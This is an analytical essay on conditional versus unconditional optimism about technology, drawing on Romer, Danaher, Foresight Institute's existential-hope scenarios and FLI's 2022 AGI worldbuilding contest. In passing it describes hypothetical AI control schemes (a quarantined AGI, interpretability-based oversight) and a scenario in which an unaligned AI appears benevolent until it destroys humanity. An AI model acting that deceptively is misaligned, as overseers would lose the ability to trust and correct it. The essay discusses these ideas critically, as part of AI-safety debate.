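# Conditional optimism and unconditional boosterism in technology advocacy

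## What makes optimism about a technology conditional?

Conditional optimism is the view that a good outcome is achievable if people do certain named things, or if certain facts turn out to hold. The American economist Paul Romer used the term in a 2016 blog post, *Conditional Optimism*, which he reposted in October 2018, when he shared the Nobel prize in economics. Romer describes two children who both expect something good. One is waiting for presents, which Romer calls complacent optimism because the child expects a good outcome without doing anything to bring it about. The other is thinking about building a treehouse and, unlike the first child, can say what the outcome depends on: wood, nails and some friends willing to help.

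Some advocates of a new technology say it could do enormous good provided that people solve certain problems first. Others promise the good without saying what it depends on, or assume the conditions will be met. This second habit can fairly be called unconditional boosterism. It differs from complacency, since many boosters work very hard on the technology itself.

### Progress that only seems free

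Romer's post grew out of a puzzle about natural resources. Schwerhoff and Stuermer (2019), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth*, found stable price trends for almost all major non-renewable resources from 1700 to 2018, even though extraction rose strongly. Romer puts the rise at two or three orders of magnitude over two centuries. Standard theory predicts that resources become scarcer and more expensive. Instead, companies kept finding cheaper ways to extract them, though from a distance the result seems to have come without effort.

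Paul Romer's theory of economic growth treats new technology as the work of researchers and entrepreneurs who respond to incentives. In the early 1980s, economists usually assumed that nothing else in the economy could influence productivity growth, as Charles Jones (2019) recounts in *Paul Romer*. Romer's argument rests on the nonrivalry of ideas, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. Jones's example is oral rehydration therapy, a recipe of minerals, salts and sugar in water that saves children with diarrhoea. Once somebody had found the recipe, any number of parents could use it.

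Suppose a company wants to double its output. It needs twice the workers, machines and materials, but it can use the same recipe in both factories. If A stands for the stock of ideas, X for the workers, machines and materials, and Y for output, then

F(A, 2X) = 2Y, and F(2A, 2X) > 2Y.

Doubling the physical inputs alone doubles output, so doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it. This is why living standards grow, but it also means that a perfectly competitive market can't reward ideas. If the market pays every worker and machine what each adds to output, those payments use up all the output and leave nothing for whoever had the idea. Discovery therefore has to be rewarded in some other way, such as through patents or public research money, and this need is the source of Romer's "if". Progress has cost so little compared with its benefits that it seems free, but people still had to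 do the things that produced it. In the interview on the Nobel Prize's *Paul M. Romer* page, he contrasts technology, which people can control, with the weather, which just happens to them.

Incentives can also steer discovery in the wrong direction. In *Why Nobel Prize winner Paul Romer sees the economy as a "huge innovation discovery machine"* (Brancaccio and Mehta, 2018), Romer gave the example of fracking, an impressive set of inventions that made oil and gas cheaper when burning them was already doing harm. The market price of fossil fuel leaves out the damage from carbon, so people can profit from inventing the wrong things. Romer would start with a very low carbon tax and commit to raising it for years. Inventors would anticipate the increases and find alternatives that avoid the tax, until nobody paid it or objected to it. In *Nobel Lecture*, Romer says this need not take a bigger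 research budget, only a different use of the money.

Romer's claim is therefore conditional, since he expects an end to extreme poverty and less environmental harm only if the right policies are in place. Those policies would require countries to coordinate, a large precondition that he supports only by saying he is willing to bet it will be easier to meet than most people think once the United States takes the lead. A list of conditions also depends on the foresight of whoever draws it up. In *AI Hype and Skepticism* (2024), an episode of the podcast Me, Myself, and AI, Romer acknowledged that he had not foreseen the inequality that advances in technology would bring.

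### What a techno-optimist has to defend

Romer separates optimists by whether they think anyone has to act, while the philosopher John Danaher asks what they have to believe and how firmly. In his 2022 paper *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher defines a techno-optimist as someone who thinks that the good "prevails over the bad", now or in the future, and that technology is a large part of the reason. Improvement alone doesn't meet this definition. A miserable world would be better if everybody got an extra ice cream each week, but Danaher sees no ground for optimism in it. He concedes that people often call someone an optimist merely for expecting improvement.

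Optimism about technology varies in strength. The strongest optimists believe that the good will certainly prevail by a wide margin, and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. The weakest believe only that the good could prevail by a small margin, with technology as one important contributor. Others, in between, believe a good outcome is more likely than not. "AI will cure disease" is therefore a stronger claim than "AI could cure disease", even when the same person says both.

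Danaher thinks a techno-optimist of any strength must defend four premises. Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, which he treats as a model case, contains all four. The facts premise is about what has happened, such as falling child mortality and rising incomes. The values premise is that these are the right things to measure. The evaluation premise combines the two and holds that, by those measures, the good now prevails. The technology premise is that technology played a key role, for instance through better medicine and farming. A critic can accept any three premises and still reject the conclusion.

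Danaher thinks the strong version fails chiefly because it requires certainty about the future, and nobody knows which inventions are coming. Invention has been irregular, with long quiet spells and lucky breaks. He calls this objection "in a sense, unassailable", but adds that it applies equally to confident pessimists. The strong version also relies too much on technology itself. People have to invent machines, and can use them for harm as easily as for good, as Danaher illustrates with the nuclear bomb. A society needs ways to generate ideas, select the good ones and turn them into things. Markets select for profit and democracies for popularity, while scientists and regulators apply their own standards. None of these institutions selects specifically for ideas that make the good prevail. He concludes that any plausible techno-optimism is conditional on the right institutions as well as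 the right devices.

He defends the modest view that it is at least possible for technology to play a key role in making the good prevail. Whether it does depends to a meaningful extent on what people do together. Believing that they can succeed makes success more likely, because it leads them to act. He concludes that people should cultivate this belief and act on it.

Danaher's opening claim is hard to deny, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance is a possibility, and his claim about collective action is close to Romer's. His argument depends mainly on the idea that belief improves the odds. His evidence for this comes from individuals, such as patients with HIV or breast cancer and people who idealise their romantic partners. A patient who believes in recovery may take better care of herself, but this falls well short of showing that a whole society will build better institutions because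 it feels hopeful. Both Danaher's argument and Romer's similar belief that conditional optimism motivates people better than pessimism depend on that larger claim.

### What the optimists call themselves

Hardly anyone calls themselves a "booster." The people critics describe this way usually call themselves techno-optimists or accelerationists. Accelerationism, in this setting, is the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible. Its best-known current form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc.

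People can call themselves techno-optimists whether or not their optimism is conditional. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the label for the manifesto that his firm, a16z, published in October 2023. The economics blogger Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto, then wrote *Thoughts on techno-optimism* to explain his own, more guarded use of the word. Smith first separates the belief that plenty of useful technology is left to discover from the belief that new technology will improve the world. For example, he expects great advances in autonomous drones, but expects armies to be their main users. He then divides each belief into a passive, or "unconditional", form, in which the good outcome happens whatever people do, and an active, or "conditional", form, in which it happens only if they act. Smith considers himself more active than passive, and cites the labour laws that were needed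 to make factory work tolerable.

Dave Karpf, a critic of Silicon Valley's optimism, replied that this makes Smith a "tech pragmatist" who has not yet adopted the name. *Technological Optimism and Technological Pragmatism* sets out Karpf's complaint that the wealthier techno-optimists use optimism to deflect practical questions. That may be true of some of them, but others have arguments for promising benefits without conditions, and those arguments deserve separate consideration. In either case, readers have to check the claim itself to see whether the promised benefits depend on a condition.

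### Three kinds of condition

Romer and Danaher mostly mean conditions that people can meet. Claims about AI often rest on other kinds too, and they use some terms that need defining. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, gives the typical definition as beating the best human at any cognitive task, and adds that some FAI scholars think AGI already exists on looser definitions. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and ensuring it still does so as it becomes more capable. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of a disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

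Optimism about a technology sometimes depends on people carrying out a task. A century ago, many people feared that machines would destroy jobs. Romer told Brancaccio and Mehta that things turned out well because a movement in the United States set out to give everybody a high school education, which prepared them for the new kinds of work. The outcome therefore doesn't prove that labour markets adjust on their own. When optimism depends on a task, it makes sense to ask who will do it and whether they have started.

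Optimism about a technology can depend on conditions nobody can choose, such as how hard a technical problem turns out to be. Alignment is the obvious case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. If it is easy, existing training methods are already largely enough. If it is moderately hard, a big scientific effort can succeed. If it is impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic said its job would then be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm. *How hard a problem is alignment* also ties the right plan to the difficulty. A problem the size of the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's terms, calls for far more funding, whereas an impossible one calls for an enforced pause.

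Enthusiasm cannot change a background variable such as how hard alignment is, but evidence can change what people believe about it. The recent evidence is encouraging up to a point. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged that current models were pretty well aligned, but that researchers had yet to meet the hard part, overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. His colleague Jan Leike was more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (early 2026). He thought the problem increasingly looked solvable, but warned that the work of solving it still had to be done. Anthropic had pointed out in 2023 that the worst cases might look just like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Good results so far should therefore raise hopes somewhat, but they cannot rule out the worst cases.

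A third sort of condition is a stipulation, something an author assumes for the sake of an exercise without claiming that it will happen. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he gave the new figure "even assuming no further progress is made on alignment". This is an assumption and not a forecast, so the likelihood of further progress is no objection to it. Because Dalrymple assumed something unhelpful, his estimate without that assumption should be lower than 5–8% if more research lowers the risk. When an author stipulates something helpful, such as that alignment succeeds, the real prospects are worse than the author describes.

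### What it costs to forget the condition

Elementary probability gives the size of the mistake. Write C for the condition, and P(good | C) for the probability of a good outcome given that C holds. Then

P(good) = P(C) × P(good | C) + P(not C) × P(good | not C).

Suppose, for illustration, that the condition has a 0.6 chance of holding, and that the chance of a good outcome is 0.9 if it holds and 0.1 if it fails. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, but a reader who remembers the promise and forgets the condition would believe it is 0.9.

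The gap of 0.32 is P(not C), 0.4, multiplied by the difference the condition makes, 0.8. Forgetting the condition is harmless when it is nearly certain to hold or hardly affects the outcome. It does the most damage when the condition is both doubtful and important, and the more careful writers describe alignment this way. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has written that the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7%, given political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety work. Transformer also reports that he thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Anybody who repeats the 7% without mentioning the political will makes the same mistake as in the example.

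How a reader can use the formula depends on the kind of condition C is. If C is a task, effort raises P(C), and with these numbers every extra 0.1 adds 0.08 to the chance of a good outcome. If C is a background variable, such as alignment proving easy, effort cannot change P(C), but it can improve the odds of a good outcome if C fails. Raising P(good | not C) from 0.1 to 0.3 would raise the overall probability of a good outcome to 0.66. If C is a stipulation, its author gives no value for P(C), and a reader who wants an overall probability has to find one elsewhere.

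An advocate can also arrive at 0.9 honestly. If they think the technology will do good whether or not C holds, they would put P(good | not C) at 0.9 as well, and the formula then gives 0.9 whatever the value of P(C). They disagree with the conditional optimist about the world and need to argue for their view. A reader who has merely forgotten the "if" arrives at the same number without an argument for it.

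## What do existential-hope writers say must happen first?

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord coined the term "existential hope" as a counterpart to existential risk in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), a four-page report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their definition contains no condition. Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that has promoted nanotechnology and other ambitious technologies since 1986, later built a public programme around the idea and added a condition. How strict that condition is varies a good deal from one piece of writing to the next.

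### The 2015 definition

Cotton-Barratt and Ord started with the problem of defining an existential catastrophe. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, watches everybody so closely that nobody can rebel, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills the last humans. The simplest definition counts only extinction, so it would count the eruption but not the takeover, though the regime had already done most of the damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition handles this case because it also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. But it struggles if the regime leaves a slight chance of escape. If people eventually get out, the loss wasn't permanent, so it seems odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe, even though anyone worried about existential catastrophes would want to prevent it.

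Their solution is to use expected value, the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. An existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. An existential eucatastrophe is an event that makes expected value much higher than before. (J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.) Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

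For example, suppose a flourishing future is worth 100 and any other future is worth nothing. If humanity has an even chance of flourishing, the expected value is 50. If the regime then takes over, leaving a 2% chance that people escape and regain their old prospects, the expected value falls to 0.02 × 50 = 1. If the chance of escape then disappears, the value falls from 1 to 0, which counts as a second catastrophe. If people escape instead, the value rises from 1 to 50, which is a eucatastrophe.

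A eucatastrophe can happen without anyone doing anything. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the origin of life as a probable example, and it would count even if it was pure luck. They still say people should seek eucatastrophes as well as avoid catastrophes, and describe this as steering towards a world well prepared for whatever obstacles come. The post announcing *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* gave Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, despite its name, as an example of an organisation increasing existential hope.

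An unstated implication of the definition is that meeting a doubtful precondition raises expected value immediately if a good future depends heavily on it. Solving alignment could therefore be a eucatastrophe in itself, years before anyone received a cure or a dividend from the AI it made safe.

### How the "if" came in

Wikipedia's definition of existential hope has gained a condition. An August 2025 copy of the article, Cliffipedia's *Existential hope*, defines the term without conditions, as the prospect of developments that greatly enhance humanity's potential. A March 2026 copy of *Existential hope* adds "so long as we commit to bringing them to reality".

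The new wording is close to how Foresight uses the term. *What if the future could actually be good?*, the introduction to the Existential Hope programme's newsletter, describes existential hope as the belief that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had used the term to mean an objective probability. The programme's team adds that great outcomes "aren't guaranteed, but they're possible if we act intentionally and ambitiously".

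That condition is less specific than the ones in Romer's treehouse example. Romer's child could name the wood and the nails, whereas a reader of this introduction learns mainly that friends should be willing to help. After mentioning carbon removal, the prevention of age-related illness and the use of AI in decision-making, the team also writes that "we have the tools to make the future go well". Taken literally, this means the technical preconditions are already met and only willingness is in doubt. But a newsletter introduction has to be short, so the programme's longer work is a better basis for judging it.

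*Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) describes a one-day workshop in San Francisco where Ord and others spoke. The participants wrote six short scenarios of good futures. In "Flying Cows", people travel on flying electric bicycles powered by unlimited clean energy, after overcoming climate change and the concentration of AI in corporate hands. The challenges in "Epistemic Revolution" are keeping data private and stopping a few people from controlling AI. The participants who wrote about AI that helps people live by their own values said society must make sure the AI shares those values, but they didn't suggest how.

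The other three scenarios lack even that. "Good Singularity" has technology advancing at the optimum rate, "always in alignment with human values". Its signs of progress after ten years include fewer wars and higher approval ratings for Congress, but these wouldn't explain why things were going well. In a scenario about partnership between humans and AI, AGI simply provides abundance, and in one about living in space, somebody has already found a cheap and plentiful source of energy. The participants can't be faulted for not producing an alignment plan in a day's workshop, but half the scenarios include no obstacles at all, even though the organisers had asked for a balance between risks and opportunities.

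### Bostrom's solved world

Nick Bostrom also skips the obstacles in *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* (2024), but he tells the reader so. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, dealt with what might happen if people lost control of AI far more capable than themselves. In *Deep Utopia* he asks the reader to suppose that people develop such AI safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it creates. The supposition covers politics as well as engineering, because a world in which a tyrant controlled safe AI would not be solved.

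Bostrom then asks what people would do with their lives. Machines would do all the paid work and remove the practical reason for much of what people do in their free time. A medical treatment could give people the same health benefits as exercise, and they might be able to acquire knowledge directly instead of studying. If every activity has a shortcut like this, it is hard to say why anyone should make an effort. Most of the book is about whether pleasure, interest, purpose and meaning could survive.

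In the formula for a good outcome, Bostrom investigates P(good | C), how good things would be if the condition held, but not P(C), the probability that it will hold. This is useful because if life in a solved world turned out to be empty, solving the technical and political problems would be worth less than most optimists suppose. But the book gives no reason to think that anybody will solve them, so it should not make readers more confident about alignment.

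Stating assumptions first also lets readers check them against events. *AI in 2035*, a hopeful scenario about a humane future with AI, starts with three assumptions its author calls mild. One is that there will be no fundamental leaps towards AGI. Readers who think AGI already exists can give the scenario less weight.

### Two scenarios for 2035

*AI Pathways*, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, is the Foresight Institute's most detailed attempt to describe a route to a good future. The institute published it in August 2025. Petrini and Erkers interviewed researchers and technologists, asked for several rounds of comments, and produced two scenarios for 2035. Thirteen people contributed to each scenario, and Cotton-Barratt was among the contributors to the first.

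That scenario is about Tool AI, powerful AI that people can control and that has limited ability to act on its own. Petrini and Erkers explore whether it could deliver many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI. The other scenario is about d/acc, or defensive acceleration, an approach to technology associated with Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. In this scenario, communities and open networks drive progress from the bottom up, with an emphasis on privacy, resilience and defence.

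In its launch post, Foresight Institute describes each scenario as "plausible given specific conditions" and warns readers not to take either as the official position of any contributor. In a shorter announcement, it calls them starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements". Criticism should therefore focus on whether the conditions are the right ones and whether anyone could meet them. The main conditions fall roughly into the following groups.

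| Scenario | What has to happen or be true | Who could bring it about | Type of condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Developers scale up controllable tools and hold back from general, autonomous agents | AI companies, and governments able to hold all of them to it | Choice |
| Tool AI | Limited tools turn out to be enough for most of the benefits expected from AGI | Nobody | Background variable |
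| Tool AI | Public funds own shares in AI infrastructure and robots, and pay citizens dividends | National and regional governments | Choice |
| d/acc | Engineers build defence and privacy into systems from the start | Developers and the people who fund them | Choice |
| d/acc | Local power and storage earn enough to pay for themselves | Grid operators and regulators, in part | Partly a choice, partly a background variable |
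| d/acc | Many separate groups coordinate without a central authority | Everybody involved, but no one alone | Choice |

The Tool AI scenario depends most on the background variable in its second row, whether narrow systems can do the science that people expect from AGI. A government could forbid autonomous agents tomorrow and still not know the answer. If narrow systems can't do that science, keeping to tools means giving up some of the benefits, and every company or country then has a stronger reason to abandon that limit.

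Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an American AI safety organisation, and contributed to the scenario, has described the choice in more detail. In his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he sorts AI systems by how autonomous, general and capable they are. Systems strong in only one of these are the least worrying, while those strong in two need major efforts to manage. He wants a "gate" to stay closed to systems that combine all three. He doesn't claim that the systems outside this group are safe, and compares them to a chainsaw, which can still cause serious injury, and the combined systems to a pet tiger. In May 2026, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, he listed the safeguards that tools under human control would need: legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and cooperation between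 countries.

The d/acc scenario is easier to picture because much of it concerns ordinary infrastructure. Solar panels and batteries earn money by trading electricity and stabilizing the grid, and they supply local power when the grid fails. Container farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their careers between universities, open-source projects and markets where people bet on whether results will hold up. Petrini and Erkers admit that the benefits would be uneven, since rich communities could afford several days of backup power while poorer regions stayed exposed to blackouts. The Tool AI scenario includes a similar admission that poverty would persist. Erkers also discussed the tension between safety and speed, and the possibility of combining the two pathways, in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice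 Erkers)* (2025).

Scenarios are often written as history, which makes their conditions sound settled and harder to notice. Parts of the d/acc scenario look back from 2035, so Petrini and Erkers put its preconditions in the past tense. They write, for instance, that falling costs and new sources of income "made distributed systems profitable". In 2025 that was an open question that depended on battery prices and electricity market rules.

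Readers can also find out what the scenarios need more easily than who should provide it. On the home page, Foresight Institute asks policymakers to consider how their proposals would fare in different futures, researchers to look for neglected questions, funders to spot places where support would help, and citizens to compare the scenarios with the future they would like. These are sensible uses of a scenario, but none of them makes a particular person responsible for meeting a particular condition.

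### An interim future

Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, "at least for the near term". The interviewees were not a random sample, so their preference is weak evidence of what experts in general think. One reader of the launch post was still surprised, because only one of 39 people had voted to ban AI agents in a survey the reader ran on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader acknowledged that the survey question had implied a permanent ban.

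A member of the project team replied that people saw Tool AI as a great solution but "mostly interim", and might have reacted very differently to a world locked into it forever. The team member thought people liked it because it left open the option of AGI later, once society had absorbed the tools and prepared for something stronger.

This forum comment changes what the scenario depends on. If Tool AI is a stage on the way to AGI rather than a permanent limit, the restrictions have to be enforced only until people are ready, not indefinitely. That sounds more achievable, and it would give people time to work on alignment, but alignment would still be a precondition for AGI, and it may turn out that nobody can achieve it. Somebody would also have to decide when the preparations are good enough, while the companies waiting to build AGI will have a strong incentive to say they already are.

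### Why draw the picture at all?

Foresight's case for this kind of writing is that nobody can aim at a future they have never imagined. Its staff write on the *AI Pathways* home page that AI risks and timelines get plenty of attention "for good reasons". But they complain that few people describe futures that are both desirable and realistic, so discussion keeps returning to AGI, short timelines and centralised control. They similarly argue that most common cultural reference points for the future are frightening, such as *1984*, *Brave New World*, *Black Mirror* and "P(doom)", slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. Authorlink's *Announcing the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* reprinted a version of the argument, in which a narrow imagination limits people's options.

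They are probably right about the reference points, though a list of famous titles is weak evidence that dystopias dominate how people think. AI companies make plenty of hopeful claims about AI, and mmfli (2026), in *New AI vs. Cancer essay + meme contest*, mentions their many promises about curing cancer. But hopeful writing that explains how to achieve such outcomes seems scarce. If so, the argument supports something like *AI Pathways* much better than "Good Singularity".

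A vivid goal may distract readers from how hard it would be to reach. Flying bicycles are more memorable than the struggle over who controls AI. Foresight responds by making its scenarios more detailed, so that people can criticise and test them. It has also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about milestones in each scenario.

The comments under the launch post give this answer some support. One reader went through the d/acc scenario almost line by line and objected that batteries are still far too expensive for storing several days' electricity, though pumped water or compressed air might do it at large scale. The reader also said that growing food in containers under artificial light costs too much, and that most scientists would rather specialise than manage a portfolio of careers. Small nuclear reactors, in the reader's view, might suit places like Alaska,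 where people ship in diesel, but would struggle to compete with ordinary power stations. The reader could object to these preconditions only because Petrini and Erkers had written them down. Readers can't make the same objection about battery prices to "Good Singularity", which doesn't mention batteries.

But this was one unusually patient reader, on a forum whose members enjoy checking claims. Detail exposes the hard part only to people who read it, and most people who encounter a hopeful future will see a much shorter description.

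### Ten thousand dollars for a meme

In September 2025 the Foresight Institute offered $10,000 for the best meme conveying "a scientifically grounded, positive vision of the future", in *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize*. It used "meme" to mean an idea or image that could stick in people's minds as firmly as the dystopian ones do. The suggested subjects included abundant clean energy, an end to infectious disease and poverty, a solution to ageing, and effective global coordination.

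Commenters on the announcement mainly argued about the cost. One wanted to spend $100 and give the rest to children or animals. Another replied that popularising ideas has sometimes been extremely valuable, and that a cultural reference as significant as *1984* would be worth a year of somebody's work. A sceptic doubted that a competition of any size had more than a 5% chance of producing such a reference.

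A more basic weakness of the stated criterion, "scientifically grounded", is that it requires only that a vision be possible. It rules out magic, but an entrant could satisfy it with a picture of a world without disease, since nothing in physics forbids one. Possibility is the weakest claim an optimist can make, and Foresight did not ask what the vision depends on. Its newsletter has the same problem with titles. In May 2026 Existential Hope published a post called "When aging becomes optional", which implies to a subscriber who reads only the title that this will happen, without mentioning any conditions.

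Shortness is only part of the explanation, because one of the frightening memes on Foresight's list is short and still includes a condition. The paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI whose makers tell it to produce as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Anyone who remembers the story remembers that the makers caused the disaster by giving a very powerful system a careless goal. A picture of a clean, healthy city shows only an effect, while the paperclip story also includes a cause that people can do something about.

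A meme contest can also start from the precondition. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published an essay by its futures director, Emilia Javorsky, who had contributed to the d/acc scenario and judged Foresight's prize. Javorsky asks why AI has not cured cancer after billions of dollars of investment, and proposes a different roadmap that might lead to a cure. The institute then invited people to post memes about any of the essay's key ideas, as mmfli announced. An entrant could joke about why the money hasn't produced a cure, and people who shared the meme would spread both the hope of a cure and the idea that something must change first.

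## What do worldbuilding contests assume, and what do they ask entrants to explain?

An entry in a worldbuilding contest can run to several thousand words. Worldbuilding means constructing a detailed, internally consistent imaginary world, usually as the setting for a novel or film. Anthony Aguirre gives the example of Star Wars, where travelling faster than light is easy but AI is apparently so hard that the robots are only about as clever as people. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a contest that applied this technique to the real world's future. Aguirre and his colleague Anna Yelizarova explained the idea in FLI's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022).

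### Seven rules and fourteen questions

In its launch post, the Future of Life Institute asked for visions of a "plausible, aspirational future" with AGI and advertised more than $100,000 in prizes. First prize was $20,000, with two second prizes of $10,000 and smaller awards down to $1,000. To encourage collaboration, the organisers offered double the amount to a team of five. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 352 people in 144 teams from 44 countries took part, with 20 finalists. The public had a month to comment on the finalists before the judges ranked them.

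Every entry had to accept seven ground rules:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- The world has avoided major wars and other global disasters.
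- Life in 2045 is no dystopia, and people have good reason for hope.

Entrants had to submit a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic for each year. They also had to write two short stories about a day in somebody's life in 2045, answer fourteen questions, and make a picture, video, piece of music or other non-text work. The questions covered arms races, the distribution of wealth, human rights, the life expectancy of rich and poor, and how people found fulfilment.

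The rules therefore stipulate that AGI arrives by 2040 and that nothing terrible has happened by 2045, but not that anyone has solved alignment. In their first question, the organisers asked entrants to explain in fewer than 250 words how AGI had "remained safe and controlled, at least so far". Later in January they added a note to the launch post, explaining that they had chosen the rules to make entrants work out "how exactly we might avoid power upsets, wars, and catastrophes".

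The contest's organisers assumed a good outcome and asked which conditions people had met to reach it. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* does roughly the reverse, assuming that people have met the conditions and asking how good life would be. An answer to the contest's question can be useful even if the imagined outcome is unlikely, provided that it includes something people could do.

One finalist, who went on to win, told readers that the contest was for future histories in which somebody had solved the alignment problem before 2045. The finalist was inviting them to check whether the entrants had solved it, but this description treats the contest's hardest question as a premise. It is also inaccurate, because an entrant could follow all seven rules without solving alignment. One prize-winning team did so by keeping the only AGI in quarantine. A commenter on the launch post suggested a darker scenario,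 in which an unaligned AI makes life nicer every year until 2045 and destroys humanity by 2050. Such an entry would comply with the rules as written, though the commenter expected the judges to mark it down for not being aspirational.

### The "easy mode" objection

The launch post received 55 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, and several were hostile. The most useful objection came from a commenter who was happy for the organisers to ask for a good future. How well the future goes depends partly on things people can't really influence, such as how hard alignment is, how quickly AI improves once it reaches human level, and whether smaller accidents give any warning. The commenter worried that entrants who had to arrive at a good 2045 would set these variables to "easy mode".

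The commenter compared this to preparing for COVID in January 2020 by asking people for stories in which few died and the economy hardly suffered. Writers would imagine a less infectious and less deadly virus, better masks and vaccines, and people who complied with lockdowns. A government that based its plans on these stories might impose lockdowns harsh enough to do economic and psychological damage but too weak to control the real virus.

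The same problem would arise even if every entrant were honest and well informed. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment has a 0.3 chance of being easy, and that the chance of a good outcome is 0.9 if it is easy and 0.2 if it is hard. Then

P(easy | good) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

Alignment is easy in about two thirds of the good futures, but in less than a third of all futures. An entrant who accurately described a typical good future would therefore probably describe one in which alignment is easy. Anyone who adopted the policies in that entry would be preparing for easy alignment, although hard alignment is more than twice as likely.

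The commenter suggested telling entrants to start with realistic background variables and then describe what people do to reach a good future. Those actions could be extremely difficult, since people can still aim for them. With the numbers above, entrants would assume that alignment is hard and explain how people could raise the 0.2. Judges could also mark down entrants who relied on luck.

One of the organisers agreed that the interesting cases were those in which things turn out well "due to agency rather than luck", and said the team would think about adjusting the rules. The commenter replied that warning the entrants mattered less than warning anyone who later tried to learn from their worlds. This mattered in practice because the institute had said it hoped to find ideas for its policy work and public messages. Its page about the finished competition still lists the original seven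 rules.

Aguirre had a reason to expect useful ideas. In 2019 the institute ran a similar exercise with about 40 or 50 people, who imagined AI assistants with a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as doctors and lawyers must. He said this led to two published papers. A legislator could consider such a duty without believing the rest of the imagined world, so the objection hardly affects it. But this is one example, chosen by an organiser, and a plan for controlling AGI would depend much more on how hard AGI turned out to be to control.

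### Was it propaganda?

The commenter Czynski thought the contest was beyond repair, arguing that an AGI that could improve itself would transform the whole economy in months. A world could not have had AGI for five years and still have orderly change and the same three great powers, so entrants would have to write the ending first and then twist the story to reach it. Czynski also cited "Eutopia is Scary", an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, to argue that a truly good future would frighten people today, much as the present would shock Benjamin Franklin. Czynski concluded that a contest for familiar, reassuring futures would produce propaganda, which the institute might come to believe.

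An organiser responsible for the rules replied that they had wanted an interesting scenario, but "not too interesting". They had kept much of the rest of the world unchanged in the spirit of "varying one thing at a time", and did not claim that this was the most probable future. The organiser added that rapid takeoff, a very fast climb from AGI to far more powerful AI, was not guaranteed. Forecasters on Metaculus at the time gave about a 20% chance that the climb would take more than 60 months. The organisers also planned to try more radical assumptions in later exercises.

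Changing one thing at a time works well when the other things can stay as they are. AGI would probably upset the balance of power between countries, so a stable balance in 2045 would need its own explanation. Aguirre acknowledged this tension in the podcast and said that resolving it was part of the entrants' job. One sceptical commenter proposed a world in which the AGI holds the real power, but people have asked it to introduce new technology slowly and to keep delegating decisions to the old governments. This fits the rules, though it depends on somebody having already built an AGI that does what people ask.

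Another commenter defended the contest despite expecting AGI to end badly. The commenter argued that if there is a 70% chance of disaster, it is fine to write a story about the other 30%, but a story about a 0.001% chance could mislead readers by making the outcome seem likelier than it is. On this view, whether a hopeful story is dishonest depends on how improbable its outcome is and whether readers know that.

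Czynski's charge of "propaganda" seems too strong for a contest whose organisers published their assumptions and said the entries were not predictions. Yelizarova's optimism was conditional, since she wanted to inspire people "not in a naive way", but in the sense that something good was worth working towards "if we tackle these problems". The charge would be fairer if the institute used the finished worlds in its public messages without repeating the assumptions behind them.

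### How the winners kept AGI safe

The winning world, "Bridging Demonstration", is one of the stranger entries. Another finalist, Jackson Wagner, recommended it in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* to readers who wanted an AI to design a symbiotic fungus that makes people healthier and more intelligent. In its plan for safety, researchers learn to read an AI's internal store of knowledge by looking for patterns they can recognise, such as the facts that the sky and the sea are both blue and that one is above the other. They then use the AI's predictions to find out what would happen if it had free access to the internet, for instance whether people would still be walking around in a hundred years. If not, they take this evidence to world leaders, who stop the race to build AGI and set up a joint project to align it.

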